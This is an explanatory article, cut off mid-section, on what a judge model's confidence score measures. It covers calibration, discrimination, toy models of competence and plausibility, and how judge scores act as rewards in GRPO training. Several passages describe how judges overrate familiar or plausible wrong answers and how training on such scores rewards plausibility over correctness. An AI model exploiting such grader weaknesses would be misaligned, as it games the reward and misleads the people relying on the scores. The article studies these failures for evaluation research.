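# What a judge model's confidence measures: the quality of the answer, or the judge's own competence and familiarity

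## Judge models and what their confidence is supposed to report

A judge model is a language model that grades an answer, called the candidate, which may come from another language model, a person or the judge itself. The judge reads a question and a candidate and returns a verdict, often with a number for how sure it is. Developers adopted judge models because human grading is slow and costly, and because most chatbot requests have no answer key that a simple program could check. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang et al., 2023) found that GPT-4's preferences between chatbot answers matched those of human raters more than 80% of the time, about as often as the raters matched each other.

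Developers have since also begun using judges' scores as rewards when training other models. A reader who sees "90%" beside an answer will naturally assume the answer has a 90% chance of being right. There is some basis for that reading if the judge could have answered the question itself, but the basis is much less clear if it could not, because several things besides the quality of the answer could have produced the number.

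### How a judge grades

In single grading, the prompt contains a question and one candidate answer, and the judge returns a score or a word such as "correct". An example prompt in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) assigns the model the role of expert evaluator and requires it to give its reasoning before a rating from 1 to 10. In pairwise grading, the judge sees two candidates and picks the better one. This can reveal small differences that single scores miss, but the order of the candidates affects the verdict. When Zheng and colleagues swapped the order of two similar answers, GPT-4 picked the same answer only 65% of the time.

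A pairwise verdict is also only relative, so a judge can be 90% confident that A is better even when both answers are wrong. For this reason, *RealMath-Eval* (2026) counts reward modelling among the uses that call for single grading, where the score has to be meaningful on its own.

Either format can include a reference answer, so that the judge mostly compares two texts instead of having to work out what a right answer would be, as it does in reference-free judging. Zheng and colleagues gave GPT-4 ten maths questions, showing the candidate answers in both orders, and counted how often it accepted a wrong answer: 14 times out of 20 with the default prompt, 6 with a prompt for step-by-step reasoning, and 3 with a reference solution. In at least one case, GPT-4 could solve the problem when asked separately but went wrong when it was shown the candidate answers. That was a small test of a 2023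 model, but *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) reports that, across eleven open models, a reference raised agreement with human labels from 67.8% to 73.6%.

Li, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *JEV-as-a-Judge*, make a related distinction between verdicts that a judge can read directly from the text and verdicts that it must derive. They compared JEV, a cheap commercial judge that returns only probabilities, with GPT-6. JEV stayed within three points of GPT-6 when the text contained what the judge needed for the verdict, but trailed by 7 to 28 points on expert knowledge, code, mathematics and logic puzzles.

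### Three ways to obtain a confidence

The simplest way to get a judge model's confidence is to ask for it, and the answer is called stated confidence. In *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Hsiao, 2026), the judge answers True or False and then gives a number from 0 to 100 for "how confident you are in your answer". The top level of the rubric is "absolutely certain", for scores of 95 and above.

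Token-probability confidence comes from the machinery underneath. A language model writes by assigning a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), and at the point where the verdict falls, the user can read those probabilities directly. Tian, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge*, give the calculation for a choice between A and B. The model has a raw score, or logit, for each letter, l(A) and l(B), and

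p(A) = e^l(A) / (e^l(A) + e^l(B)).

The confidence is whichever of p(A) and p(B) is larger. A lead of 2.2 in the logits comes out at 90%.

The remaining method is to repeat the question. Tian and colleagues ran the same prompt ten times, with some randomness in the sampling, and took the majority verdict. If seven of the ten runs pick A, the confidence is 70%.

A judge model can be overconfident whether its confidence is measured by a stated number, token probabilities or repeated sampling. On JudgeBench, a set of 350 answer pairs in which exactly one answer is correct, GPT-4o picked the right one about half the time. The average gap between its confidence and its accuracy was 39 points for the stated number, 45 for token probabilities and 47 for repeated sampling. Repeated sampling doesn't reveal a mistake that the judge makes every time. Stronger models did better on the same test. Qwen3-235B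 was right on 77% of pairs, with a gap of 12 points for stated confidence.

Researchers used to recommend token probabilities over stated confidence, but token probabilities are now often unavailable and can be uninformative. Hsiao reports that Anthropic's Claude models have never exposed them, that Google withdrew them from Gemini 3.0 Pro onward, and that OpenAI has narrowed what it returns. Qi, Dantsev and Sun (2026) found in *VERDI* that they cluster above 0.999 when the judge must answer in a structured format, and that on three Qwen3.5 models wrong verdicts tended to have higher confidence than right ones. On recent GPT models, Hsiao found stated confidence more reliable than token probabilities when the prompt warned of overconfidence and made the judge argue both sides. However, most of his tasks included the source document in the prompt, and he left out mathematics and code, so his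 result provides little evidence about questions beyond the judge's knowledge.

### Sure of the verdict, or sure of the answer

Suppose a judge returns "incorrect, 90% sure". The 90% is its confidence in the verdict, so the implied probability that the answer is correct is 10%. In general, if c is the confidence in the verdict, the probability that the answer is correct is c when the verdict is "correct" and 1 − c when it is "incorrect".

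It is easy to lose track of whether a study reports a judge's confidence in its verdict or its score for the answer's correctness. A judge that knows its subject should be more confident in all its verdicts, so it should give right answers higher correctness scores and wrong answers lower ones. If knowing the subject also raises the scores of wrong answers, something besides correctness is affecting the scores.

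Stated confidence does not always convert into a sensible probability either. In Hsiao's rubric, a confidence of 35 to 44 means the judge chose one answer although the opposite has merit, and a judge whose confidence is below 25 should consider switching. The formula turns "incorrect, 40% sure" into a 60% chance of being correct, which would rank that candidate above one marked "correct, 55% sure". The resulting probabilities are meaningless if a model uses the low end of the scale for "I'm unsure".

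In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, a study from Anthropic, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) distinguished P(True), the probability that a particular answer is correct, from P(IK), for "I know", the probability that the model would itself answer the question correctly. They described P(True) as a question about the world and P(IK) as a question about the model. To check P(IK), they sampled many answers from the model and counted the share that were right, which is the judge's competence on that question. They also conceded that a model trained to predict P(IK) might only be learning how hard questions are in general. A reward ought to be P(True), but experiments are needed to determine whether the P(True) a judge returns is partly P(IK).

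### Calibration and discrimination

A judge is calibrated if its confidence matches how often the answers are right, so that 80% of the answers it scores at 80% are right. Discrimination is how well its scores separate right answers from wrong ones. A judge can be well calibrated but discriminate poorly, or the reverse.

Two hypothetical judges rate ten candidate answers, eight right and two wrong. The constant judge gives every answer an 80% chance of being correct. The timid judge gives the right answers a 60% chance and the wrong ones 50%.

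| | Eight right answers | Two wrong answers | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant judge | 80% each | 80% each | 0 | 0.5 |
| Timid judge | 60% each | 50% each | 42 points | 1.0 |

The table reports expected calibration error (ECE), the usual measure of calibration error. With answers grouped by score, ECE is the average gap between each group's average score and the share of its answers that were right, weighted by group size. AUROC, the standard measure of discrimination, is the chance that a randomly drawn right answer scores higher than a randomly drawn wrong one, with ties counting half. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5.

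So the constant judge is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't show which two answers are wrong. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (Agnihotri and Kapoor, 2026) does not rank judges by ECE for this reason. The timid judge is far worse calibrated, but a few labelled examples would be enough to correct it by mapping 60% to "right" and 50% to "wrong". Remapping can't make the constant judge separate right answers from wrong ones, because it gives every answer the same confidence.

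A judge can be well calibrated over a whole set of questions but poorly calibrated on parts of it. Say six of the ten questions were easy, with all six answers right, and four were hard, with two right. The constant judge's confidence was then 20 points too low on the easy questions and 30 points too high on the hard ones, and the errors cancelled. Something similar happens with real judges. *Calibrating LLM Judges* (Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues, 2025) measured the stated confidence of one 8-billion-parameter judge on two benchmarks. The ECE was under 1 point on RewardBench and 26 points on the harder JudgeBench. The paper's explanation is that an overconfident judge looks well calibrated on an easy set, where nearly every verdict is right. A calibration figure therefore depends on the mix of questions as well as on the judge.

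AUROC figures need a similar check, because some measure how well a score separates good answers from bad ones, while others measure how well a judge's confidence separates its correct verdicts from its mistaken ones. *Is Jev a Good Multilingual Judge?* (2026) reports the second kind for JEV, with 0.84 on multilingual knowledge questions and 0.68 on pairwise comparisons.

### From score to reward

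In reinforcement learning, the model in training writes answers, each answer receives a number, and the training makes high-scoring answers more likely. In mathematics and programming the number can come from an answer key or from tests. Where there is no key, a judge can supply it. Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, show the judge a problem and a solution, ask "Is the answer correct?", and use the log-probability of "Yes" as the reward. Shen, Tu and Wang (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning-based Semi-supervised Knowledge Distillation with LLM-as-a-Judge*, compute a similar reward from the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" on unlabelled maths problems. (The phrase has another sense too: Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence as a Reward*, mean the probability that a model gives to the final answer in its own solution, with no verdict involved.)

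A judge's confidence can work well as a training reward. Agnihotri and Kapoor trained a small model using a judge's probability of "correct" as the reward, and its accuracy on a standard maths test rose from 72.2% to 76.8%, almost the same as the 76.9% from training on the answer key. Large developers also use judges in training. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) lists Kimi K2, GLM-5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V4 among the systems whose makers build rubric-like criteria into training or data preparation. According to Agnihotri and Kapoor, the Kimi and DeepSeek reports don't state whether the judge's scores are calibrated.

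A common training algorithm, GRPO, has the model write a group of answers to the same problem and credits each answer with its score minus the group's average. If a judge gives every answer the same score, the model learns nothing, since every difference is zero. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a similar case, in which an 8-billion-parameter judge was accurate on a fixed test set but gave almost identical scores within every group examined. A 1.7-billion-parameter judge with more varied scores trained the better model. Uniform overconfidence does no harm, because adding ten points to every score also raises the average by ten, but training suffers when a wrong answer outscores the others in its group. According to *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026), scores read from a model's token probabilities measure plausibility, and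 training on them teaches a model to produce "the most plausible answers".

Using a judge much stronger than the model in training doesn't entirely fix this, partly because the problems worth training on are the ones the model often fails, and some of those are hard for the judge too. Agnihotri and Kapoor used a judge of about 27 billion parameters for a model of 1.7 billion. On the problems that the small model mostly failed, the judge's average probability of "correct" was 0.28, while 17% of the answers were right. The judge still ranked the answers well (AUROC 0.89), so the failure was in calibration. In a separate test on other models' answers, those that the judge scored above 0.9 before any calibration were right 76% of the time on graduate-level science questions (only 49 answers) and 74% of the time on code (487 answers). Agnihotri and Kapoor attribute this to limits on what the judge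 can know, since the science is beyond a model of that size and a judge that reads code without running it can miss the case that fails. A developer training its best model may also have no stronger judge to use. By their account, DeepSeek-V4 acts as its own judge.

### A wrong answer at 90%

A judge model might be asked to grade a two-page solution to a competition combinatorics problem without a reference answer. The solution has clean notation, labeled cases, and a boxed final number, but the number is wrong because the third case counts some arrangements twice. The judge returns "correct, 90%", although it solves the problem only once in ten tries on its own.

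Li and colleagues found that GPT-6 reported a confidence of 0.9 or more on 25% to 41% of its errors in pairwise grading, depending on the benchmark and the order of the answers. When grading prose without a reference, every language-model judge they tested had near-chance accuracy but was still confident.

Four different things could lie behind the 90%:

- **The quality of the answer.** The judge checked the argument, its scores do track correctness, and this is one of the misses that "90%" allows for.
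- **Competence.** The judge is good at combinatorics in general, and the number reflects its standing in the subject more than its check of this solution.
- **Familiarity.** The text runs along lines the judge finds easy to predict, which researchers usually measure by perplexity (low when each token is one the model expected).
- **Plausibility.** The solution has the look of a correct one, with a sensible method and a number of about the right size, and the judge has no answer of its own to set against it.

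The score alone cannot distinguish these, but changing the item or the judge can. If the judge is measuring quality, correcting the double count and leaving the rest of the prose alone should raise its score. Rewording the solution without changing the mathematics should move the score only if it depends on familiarity or surface plausibility. A score that rested on plausibility should fall if the judge is replaced with one that can solve the problem, or if the same judge has to settle on its own answer before it may use the candidate (commit-first judging).

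## How answer quality, competence and familiarity combine in one number

A toy model with invented numbers illustrates how a judge that can solve few of the questions might still return high scores.

### A judge that sometimes knows the answer

Suppose that with probability s the judge knows the answer to a question and uses it, giving a right candidate a score of 1 and a wrong one a score of 0. Otherwise it has nothing to check the candidate against, and it gives a plausibility score, f, for how much the candidate looks like a correct answer. The average scores are

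right answers: s + (1 − s)f

wrong answers: (1 − s)f.

The gap between these averages is s for any f, but when s is small, the level of the scores depends largely on f.

| s | f | Right answers | Wrong answers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.90 |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.92 | 0.72 | 0.20 |

The judge in the top row can correctly answer nine questions in ten, while the judge in the bottom row can answer only one in five. The bottom judge scores right answers almost as high as the top judge does, but it gives wrong answers an average score of 0.72, compared with 0.05 for the top judge. The two judges would therefore look similar in an evaluation made up mostly of right answers.

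Psychologists who study perception use signal detection theory to separate the gap from the level in much the same way. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) applies the theory to language models. Sensitivity is the distance between the evidence an observer gets when a signal is present and when it is absent. The criterion is how much evidence the observer needs before answering "yes". In the toy model, s acts like sensitivity, and raising f is roughly like lowering the criterion.

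### When a familiar wrong answer wins

If familiar wording makes an answer look more plausible, f will differ between answers to the same question. A wrong answer then outscores a right one on average when

(1 − s)f(wrong) > s + (1 − s)f(right),

which simplifies to

f(wrong) − f(right) > s / (1 − s).

For a judge with s = 0.2, a wrong answer averages higher than a right one if its f is more than 0.25 higher. For example, a familiar wrong answer with an f of 0.95 averages 0.76, while an unfamiliar right answer with an f of 0.60 averages 0.68. The difference in f has to exceed about 0.11 for a judge that solves a combinatorics problem once in ten tries (s = 0.1), and about 0.67 for a judge with s = 0.4.

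At s = 0.5 the difference would have to exceed 1, which is impossible because f lies between 0 and 1. So once the judge knows and uses the answer at least half the time, familiarity can't put a wrong answer ahead on average. It can still do so in a single grading when the judge doesn't know the answer.

### How much competence should matter

A calibrated judge's score for an answer depends partly on the judge's own ability. The score is the probability that the answer is right given the information the judge has, and an able judge has more information. If it can solve the problem, it can compare the candidate with its own solution, and its scores should be close to 1 or 0. If it can't solve the problem and can't infer anything from how the answer looks, it has only the base rate, the share of such answers that are right. When 30% of them are right, it should give every answer a score of 0.3.

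A judge's confidence should therefore depend to some extent on its competence. If half of the answers it evaluates are right, a judge with s = 0.2 may be behaving correctly when it gives right answers an average confidence of only 0.60.

The most doubtful premise here is that the judge can learn nothing from how an answer looks. An answer that gives a length in kilograms is wrong whatever the problem was, and a careful derivation is probably right more often than a careless one. In that case f should vary with how the answer looks, and should equal the share of similar-looking answers that are right. So a judge can properly rely on plausibility too, if it weights it correctly.

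The judge is overconfident because it gives high scores when it doesn't know whether an answer is right. If b is the base rate of right answers, the judge's average score over all answers is bs + (1 − s)f, which exceeds b by (1 − s)(f − b). With s = 0.2, f = 0.9 and b = 0.3, the judge's average score is 0.78, although only 30% of the answers are right. A more competent judge with the same f would be less overconfident, because it would give the score f less often.

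Whether the fallback score f is too high also depends on who wrote the answers. Suppose the judge solves a problem once in ten tries. If the answers come from a model of about the same ability, roughly 10% of them will be right, and an f of 0.9 is far too high. If they come from a much stronger model that nearly always succeeds, 0.9 could be about right. A judge that sees only a question and an answer may be unable to tell which kind of model wrote the answer.

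With enough labelled examples, a researcher can correct the average afterwards. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) points out that the share of answers a judge marks correct is generally a biased estimate of the true share. It uses human-labelled answers to estimate how often the judge accepts right answers and rejects wrong ones. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) uses a formula of the same form as bs + (1 − s)f to convert a limit on a model's true failure rate into a limit on the failure rate the judge reports.

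In the toy model the correction is

b = (average score − (1 − s)f) / s.

The correction divides by s, so when the judge is weak, a small error in f causes a large error in the result. With s = 0.2, an average score of 0.78 and an f of 0.9, the correction gives the true 30%. If the researcher had estimated f at 0.85, it would give 50%. The correction also applies only to the average, so it can't identify which answers are wrong.

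### Where the toy model is too simple

The toy model's weakest premise is that a judge that can solve a problem will use that ability when grading. *S2J* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2025) found that judges picked the worse of two answers on 14.9% to 35.2% of the problems they could solve. If the judges guessed whenever they didn't use their ability, they would have guessed right half the time, so they left it unused on about 30% to 70% of those problems.

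So s should be the share of problems the judge can solve multiplied by how often it uses that ability. A judge that can solve 60% of problems and uses the ability on 70% of those has an s of 0.42. Familiar wrong answers can still win on average with this judge, even though it can solve more than half the problems, because its s is below the 0.5 needed to prevent that.

The solve rate can also understate s, because checking an answer may be easier than finding one. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), three models wrote solutions to hard maths problems and then checked their own steps. The share of steps they checked correctly was consistently higher than the share they had written correctly. A model that approved every step would get the same figure for both, so the gap shows that the models caught some of their errors, but not that they were good at catching them.

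A judge may also be confident in its own wrong answer. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) describes a test of a judge that looked for errors in short factual answers without seeing the source text. The judge flagged 54% of the correct answers when it saw the question, but only 20% when it saw the answer alone. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on right and on wrong answers, was 14.5 points higher without the question. The paper's proposed explanation is that the question brought out the judge's own belief about the answer, which the judge then used as a reference.

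The closest published relative of the toy model assumes that this always happens. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Competence, Not Accuracy*, treat a reference-free judge as a solver that works out its own answer and accepts a candidate only if the two match. If the judge is right with probability c, it accepts right candidates with probability c. If there are k possible answers and its mistakes are spread evenly over the wrong ones, it accepts wrong candidates with probability (1 − c)/(k − 1). Its AUROC, the chance that it ranks a right answer above a wrong one, is then

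½ × (1 + c − (1 − c)/(k − 1)).

On a four-option question, the judge can tell right answers from wrong ones only if it is right more than 25% of the time, the rate expected from guessing. With open-ended answers, two wrong answers rarely match, and the AUROC approaches (1 + c)/2. The toy model gives the same result, with s in place of c, when both candidates are equally plausible and the judge knows the answer either for both or for neither. At s = 0.2, the AUROC is only 0.6.

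Models trained on similar data can give the same wrong answer, and a judge that shares the candidate's mistake will accept it. To include this in the toy model, let w be the probability that the judge holds a wrong answer and accepts only candidates that match it, and let m be the probability that a wrong candidate matches. The gap between right and wrong answers then shrinks from s to s − wm. With s = 0.2, w = 0.5 and m = 0.5, the gap is −0.05, so the judge slightly favours wrong answers even though familiarity plays no part.

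Experiments also suggest that f changes with the problem and with the writer. In *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025), 15 models graded one another's answers to maths, knowledge and reasoning problems. The judges accepted right answers more often on easier problems, but the rate at which they rejected wrong ones showed no clear trend with difficulty. In the toy model, wrong answers should score lower on easy problems if s is higher there and f stays the same.

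The fall could be too small to notice if f is already low. With f = 0.1, raising s from 0.2 to 0.9 increases the average for right answers from 0.28 to 0.91, but lowers the average for wrong answers only from 0.08 to 0.01. Alternatively, wrong answers to easy problems may look more plausible, which would offset the gain in knowledge. Zhou and colleagues also found that judges missed more errors when a stronger model had written the answer, as one would expect if stronger models make more plausible mistakes.

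### What cancels within a group of answers

Part of a judge's score may be the same for every answer to a question, perhaps because the judge finds the topic easy. Bao, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?*, looked for a similar effect in models' uncertainty about their own answers to competition maths problems. They measured how often a model's answer changed when they reworded a problem, and compared this with the share of other models that got the problem wrong. Even among problems the model had answered correctly, the average rank correlation was 0.49, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means identical rankings. For uncertainty averaged over the solution's tokens, it was only 0.14. These models were solving problems, not grading answers, so the result makes a similar effect in judges' scores plausible but doesn't demonstrate it.

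A shift common to all the answers to a question cancels when GRPO subtracts the group's average, just as uniform overconfidence does. Suppose a judge with s = 0.2 grades four answers, one of which is right. If f is 0.5, the right answer gets 0.60, the others get 0.40, and the group's average is 0.45. If f is 0.9, the right answer gets 0.92, the others get 0.72, and the average is 0.77. In both cases the right answer is 0.15 above the average and each wrong one is 0.05 below it.

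The same shift matters when a developer compares the scores with a fixed threshold. A developer who keeps only answers scoring above 0.7 would reject all four using the judge with an f of 0.5 and accept all four using the judge with an f of 0.9. The shift also matters when the developer compares answers to different questions, because a wrong answer scores 0.72 where f is 0.9 and a right answer scores 0.60 where f is 0.5.

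A judge can appear to discriminate well without reading the answers. Suppose nine of ten answers to an easy question are right, but only one of ten answers to a hard question is right. A judge that gives 0.9 to every answer to the easy question and 0.1 to every answer to the hard one is perfectly calibrated. Its AUROC over all 20 answers is 0.90, but within each question it is 0.5, no better than guessing.

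Chen and colleagues therefore recommend comparing right and wrong answers only within the same question. When Claude Sonnet graded factual answers, its AUROC was 0.86 with all questions pooled and 0.74 within questions. Guessing would give 0.5, so about a third of its apparent advantage over guessing came from differences between questions.

Familiarity can make a judge more confident in one answer than in another to the same question, and subtracting the average doesn't remove that difference. For example, the judge with s = 0.2 would give 0.68 to a right answer in unfamiliar wording, 0.76 to a wrong answer in familiar wording, and 0.48 to each of two wrong answers in unfamiliar wording. The average is 0.60, so the right answer gets a credit of 0.08 and the wrong answer in familiar wording gets 0.16, which means training would reinforce that wrong answer twice as strongly.

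Subtracting a group's average score also leaves most of the judge's random error in place. *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment* (2026) calculates how much remains. If the errors on the answers are independent, subtracting the average of a group of eight removes only an eighth of the error variance.

The standard version of GRPO then divides by the group's standard deviation, which measures how spread out the scores are:

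credit = (score − group average) / group standard deviation.

Dividing by the standard deviation of the scores can turn a tiny difference in score into a large difference in credit. For the scores 0.92, 0.72, 0.72 and 0.72, the credits are 1.73 for the top answer and −0.58 for each of the others. The credits are the same for 0.91, 0.90, 0.90 and 0.90, although a lead of 0.01 could easily come from a slightly more familiar phrase. According to *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026), the variant called Dr. GRPO differs from GRPO in leaving out this division.

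In *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared training with and without dividing by the standard deviation of the scores. The rewards were continuous scores from a separate model. Removing the division raised the win rate of an 8-billion-parameter model from 48.7% to 52.6% on a test of general instructions and from 61.1% to 68.1% on creative writing. On maths problems with a reward of exactly 0 or 1, the division made little difference. Their explanation is that the division amplifies noise when the scores are noisy and close together.

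*Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for recommendation lists. With eight lists in a group and 0/1 rewards, the effect of the division varies by at most a factor of about 1.5. When the reward is the share of 40 people who named an item, the division can, in the worst case, give one person's vote as much weight as the votes of all 40. One training run with such rewards broke down, but another that also controlled list length did well.

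A developer could avoid the problem by rounding the judge's confidence to 0 or 1, but rounding requires a threshold, which makes the common shift matter again. At a threshold of 0.7, the judge with an f of 0.9 would pass all four answers in the earlier example, leaving no difference between their scores to learn from.

### A test with four cells

To find out what a judge's confidence depends on, a study has to vary whether the answer is right separately from whether the judge can solve the question. This gives four cells. The table shows the average correctness scores of three hypothetical judges, on a set where 30% of the answers to questions they can't solve are right.

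| | Can solve, right answer | Can solve, wrong answer | Can't solve, right answer | Can't solve, wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated judge | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Judge that trusts plausible answers | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Judge that scores its own command of the subject | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

A study that included only right answers could not distinguish the calibrated judge from the one that scores its own command of the subject, because both give higher scores when they can solve the question. Wrong answers to solvable questions would distinguish them, because the calibrated judge gives those answers low scores and the other judge gives them high ones. The flaw in the judge that trusts plausible answers shows only on questions it cannot solve.

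The cell with right answers to questions the judge can't solve is the hardest to fill. If a judge grades only its own answers, the cell will be nearly or completely empty, so a researcher needs answers from people or stronger models. But if stronger models supply most of the right answers and weaker ones most of the wrong answers, the judge might be responding to the writer's style. Taking right and wrong answers to each question from the same writer avoids this.

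The researcher also has to decide what "can solve" means. A single attempt isn't enough, because a judge that solves a problem 20% of the time will count as able in one trial out of five. Zhou and colleagues sampled 64 answers from each model for each problem. The result also depends on how the researcher counts attempts that run out of space before reaching an answer. Chen and colleagues measured Claude Sonnet's accuracy on a set of graduate-level science questions at 84% when they left such attempts out and 63% when they counted them as failures.

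Even with all four cells filled, the right answers may have more familiar wording than the wrong ones. If the judge scores right answers higher on questions it can't solve, it may have checked part of the argument, or it may be responding to the familiar wording. Rewording the answers within each cell can separate these two effects.

All of this requires knowing which answers are right. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, tested whether a common reliability statistic could replace correct labels. Claude Haiku 4.5 graded 180 short science answers against checklists of ten points each. The statistic, which measures how consistently the checklist points rank the answers, was 0.522 for the judge's verdicts and 0.523 for the correct ones, so it didn't reveal the judge's mistakes. Checked against the correct labels, 4.7% of the judge's verdicts were wrong,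 and nearly all of these errors were too lenient. The judge credited 10.4% of the points that were missing from an answer and overlooked 0.1% of those that were there.

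## What changes a judge's stated confidence

One way to test what a judge's stated confidence measures is to keep the question fixed, change the answer and see how much the confidence changes. Kim and Kang (2026) did this in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, using five open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and four sets of short questions. When a wrong answer replaced the right one, stated confidence fell by about six points on average, but it would have fallen sharply if it measured the quality of the answer.

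### Same question, different answer

Kim and Kang first prompted each model to answer the questions with its best guess, on a line starting "Guess:", and the probability that the guess was correct, on a line starting "Probability:". They then ran the prompt again, but wrote an answer of their own choosing after "Guess:" and let the model fill in only the probability.

The answer they supplied was either the dataset's reference answer or a plausible wrong one that another model had given to the same question. Where they had no such wrong answer, they supplied the right answer to an unrelated question, to check that the confidence could fall at all. Confidence did fall, averaging 18% for unrelated answers, compared with 76% for plausible wrong answers and 82% for reference answers. Those averages come from different sets of questions, so the table compares answers to the same question.

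| Comparison | Average difference in stated confidence |
|---|---|
| Reference answer minus plausible wrong answer | +5.6 points |
| The same, where the wrong answer is one of the benchmark's own wrong options | +8.3 points |
| Reference answer minus the model's own wrong answer | −0.8 points |
| The model's own wrong answer minus another model's wrong answer | +4.4 points |
| Standard wording of a right answer minus an alternative wording | +11.4 points |

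The 5.6-point difference is an average over 12,540 pairs. It ranged from 2.2 points on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that the models answered here in free text, to 7.6 on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. The reference answer got higher confidence in 32% of pairs and lower confidence in 22%; the rest were ties. This gives an AUROC of 0.55 within questions, barely better than guessing. When the same models rated their own answers across whole datasets, their AUROC averaged 0.70.

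The models answered only 24% of the questions that had a plausible wrong answer correctly, so most of these pairs came from questions they couldn't answer. On the questions they got wrong, the reference answer led by 3.6 points, which implies a lead of a little over 10 points on the ones they got right. Knowing the answer therefore helped, but much less than in the toy model, where a judge that knows the answer and uses it separates right from wrong by 100 points.

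Wording affected judges' confidence more than correctness did on TriviaQA, a quiz dataset that lists several accepted forms of each answer. Judges gave the standard form 11.4 points more confidence than the first alternative listed, while replacing the standard form with a wrong answer lowered confidence by only 7.4 points. When Kim and Kang used the alternative wording for the right answer, judges were 1.9 points more confident in the plausible wrong answer. The wording effect ranged from 3 points for Llama-3-8B to 22.5 for Qwen3.5-9B.

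The likely reason is that the standard form is closer to what the models would have written. It matched the model's own correct answer 77% of the time, compared with 18% for the alternative. On questions a model had got wrong, its own answer also scored slightly higher than the correct one and 4.4 points higher than another model's wrong answer. The models were not told who had written a supplied answer, so Kim and Kang suggest that the confidence score may reflect agreement with what the model already believes.

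These models were in effect rating their own guesses, because the supplied answer appeared in the model's own reply. A judge instead reads the candidate answer in the user's message and usually treats it as someone else's work. Kim and Kang cite an earlier finding that chat models are more confident in their own answer than in the same answer attributed to the user. The average confidence of 76% in wrong answers is therefore probably higher than it would be in ordinary judging.

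It is less clear that the gap in confidence between right and wrong answers would change. A model that doesn't know the correct answer won't learn it from seeing the proposed answer in a different part of the prompt, and the models didn't know the answers to most of these questions. But the models were small and gave their confidence without any reasoning. The questions also had short factual answers, which a judge can't check by working through them, whereas it may find the error in a two-page solution that way.

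### How much the number depends on the question

If swapping the answer changes a judge's stated confidence so little, some of that confidence may depend on the question. Bao and colleagues asked models to estimate their probability of solving a competition maths problem before trying it. They compared these estimates with the problem's difficulty, defined as the share of other models that got it wrong. The rank correlation between stated uncertainty and difficulty was 0.39 on one set of 500 problems and 0.29 on the other.

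A model's stated confidence carries some information about a question's difficulty before there is any answer to rate, but other measures track difficulty better. How often a model's answer changed when the problem was reworded correlated with difficulty at 0.53 and 0.56. Asking the model to rate the difficulty from 1 to 5 also did better than asking for its chance of success, with correlations of 0.47 and 0.39.

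The weakness may be partly due to how difficulty was measured. When Bao and colleagues split their eight reference models into two groups of four, the groups' difficulty rankings correlated at 0.85 on one problem set but only 0.52 on the other. Outside mathematics, the models' self-reports still tracked difficulty, but less strongly and less consistently.

In the terms of Kadavath and colleagues, these models were reporting P(IK), their own chance of success, whereas a judge should report P(True), the chance that a given answer is correct. Kim and Kang's results suggest how a confidence score can mix the two, since the score separated a model's right answers from its wrong ones better across questions than within a single question. Neither study measured how much of a judge's score for someone else's answer comes from the question alone.

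### How overconfident judges are

Tian and colleagues did test models as judges, with 14 models choosing between two answers on JudgeBench. GPT-4o's gap of 39 points between stated confidence and accuracy was not the worst. These are some of the others:

| Judge | Accuracy | Calibration error (stated confidence) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 77% | 12 points |
| o3-mini | 74% | 16 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64% | 18 points |
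| GPT-4.1 | 63% | 26 points |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 42% | 47 points |
| Mistral-Nemo | 20% | 74 points |

The error mostly grew as accuracy fell, because the weaker judges did not lower their confidence to match. Mistral-Nemo gave a confidence within ten points of either end of the scale on 89% of pairs and was right on only 20% of those.

The figures at the bottom of the table are hard to interpret because four of the 14 judges scored well below the 50% expected from guessing between two answers. Tian and colleagues don't explain why. One possibility is that unusable replies counted as wrong, which would lower accuracy and inflate the calibration error. The stronger judges' figures don't have this problem, and those judges are still overconfident by 12 to 26 points.

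An overconfident judge's confidence scores can still be useful. GPT-4.1's confidence was within ten points of either end of the scale on 38% of pairs, and it was right on 83% of those. Its overall accuracy was 63%, which implies that it was right on about 51% of the rest, or about chance. A developer who kept only its most confident verdicts would have discarded most of the guesses, but about one in six of the remaining verdicts would have been wrong.

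Tian and colleagues also gave judges the verdicts and explanations of other models before they decided. Qwen3-235B's accuracy rose from 77% to 86%, and its calibration error fell from 12 points to 6. GPT-4o's accuracy stayed at 50% and its calibration error was no better at 44 points, even though a simple majority vote of the models was right 80% of the time.

### What raises the number inside the model

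Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, looked for the parts of a network that produce the excess confidence. They tested two 3-billion-parameter models, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, on three sets of factual questions. Each model answered a question and, in a separate step, gave its confidence in that answer from 0 to 99. For questions a model got wrong, the researchers replaced its answer with the correct one, left the rest of the text unchanged, and compared what happened inside the network with each answer.

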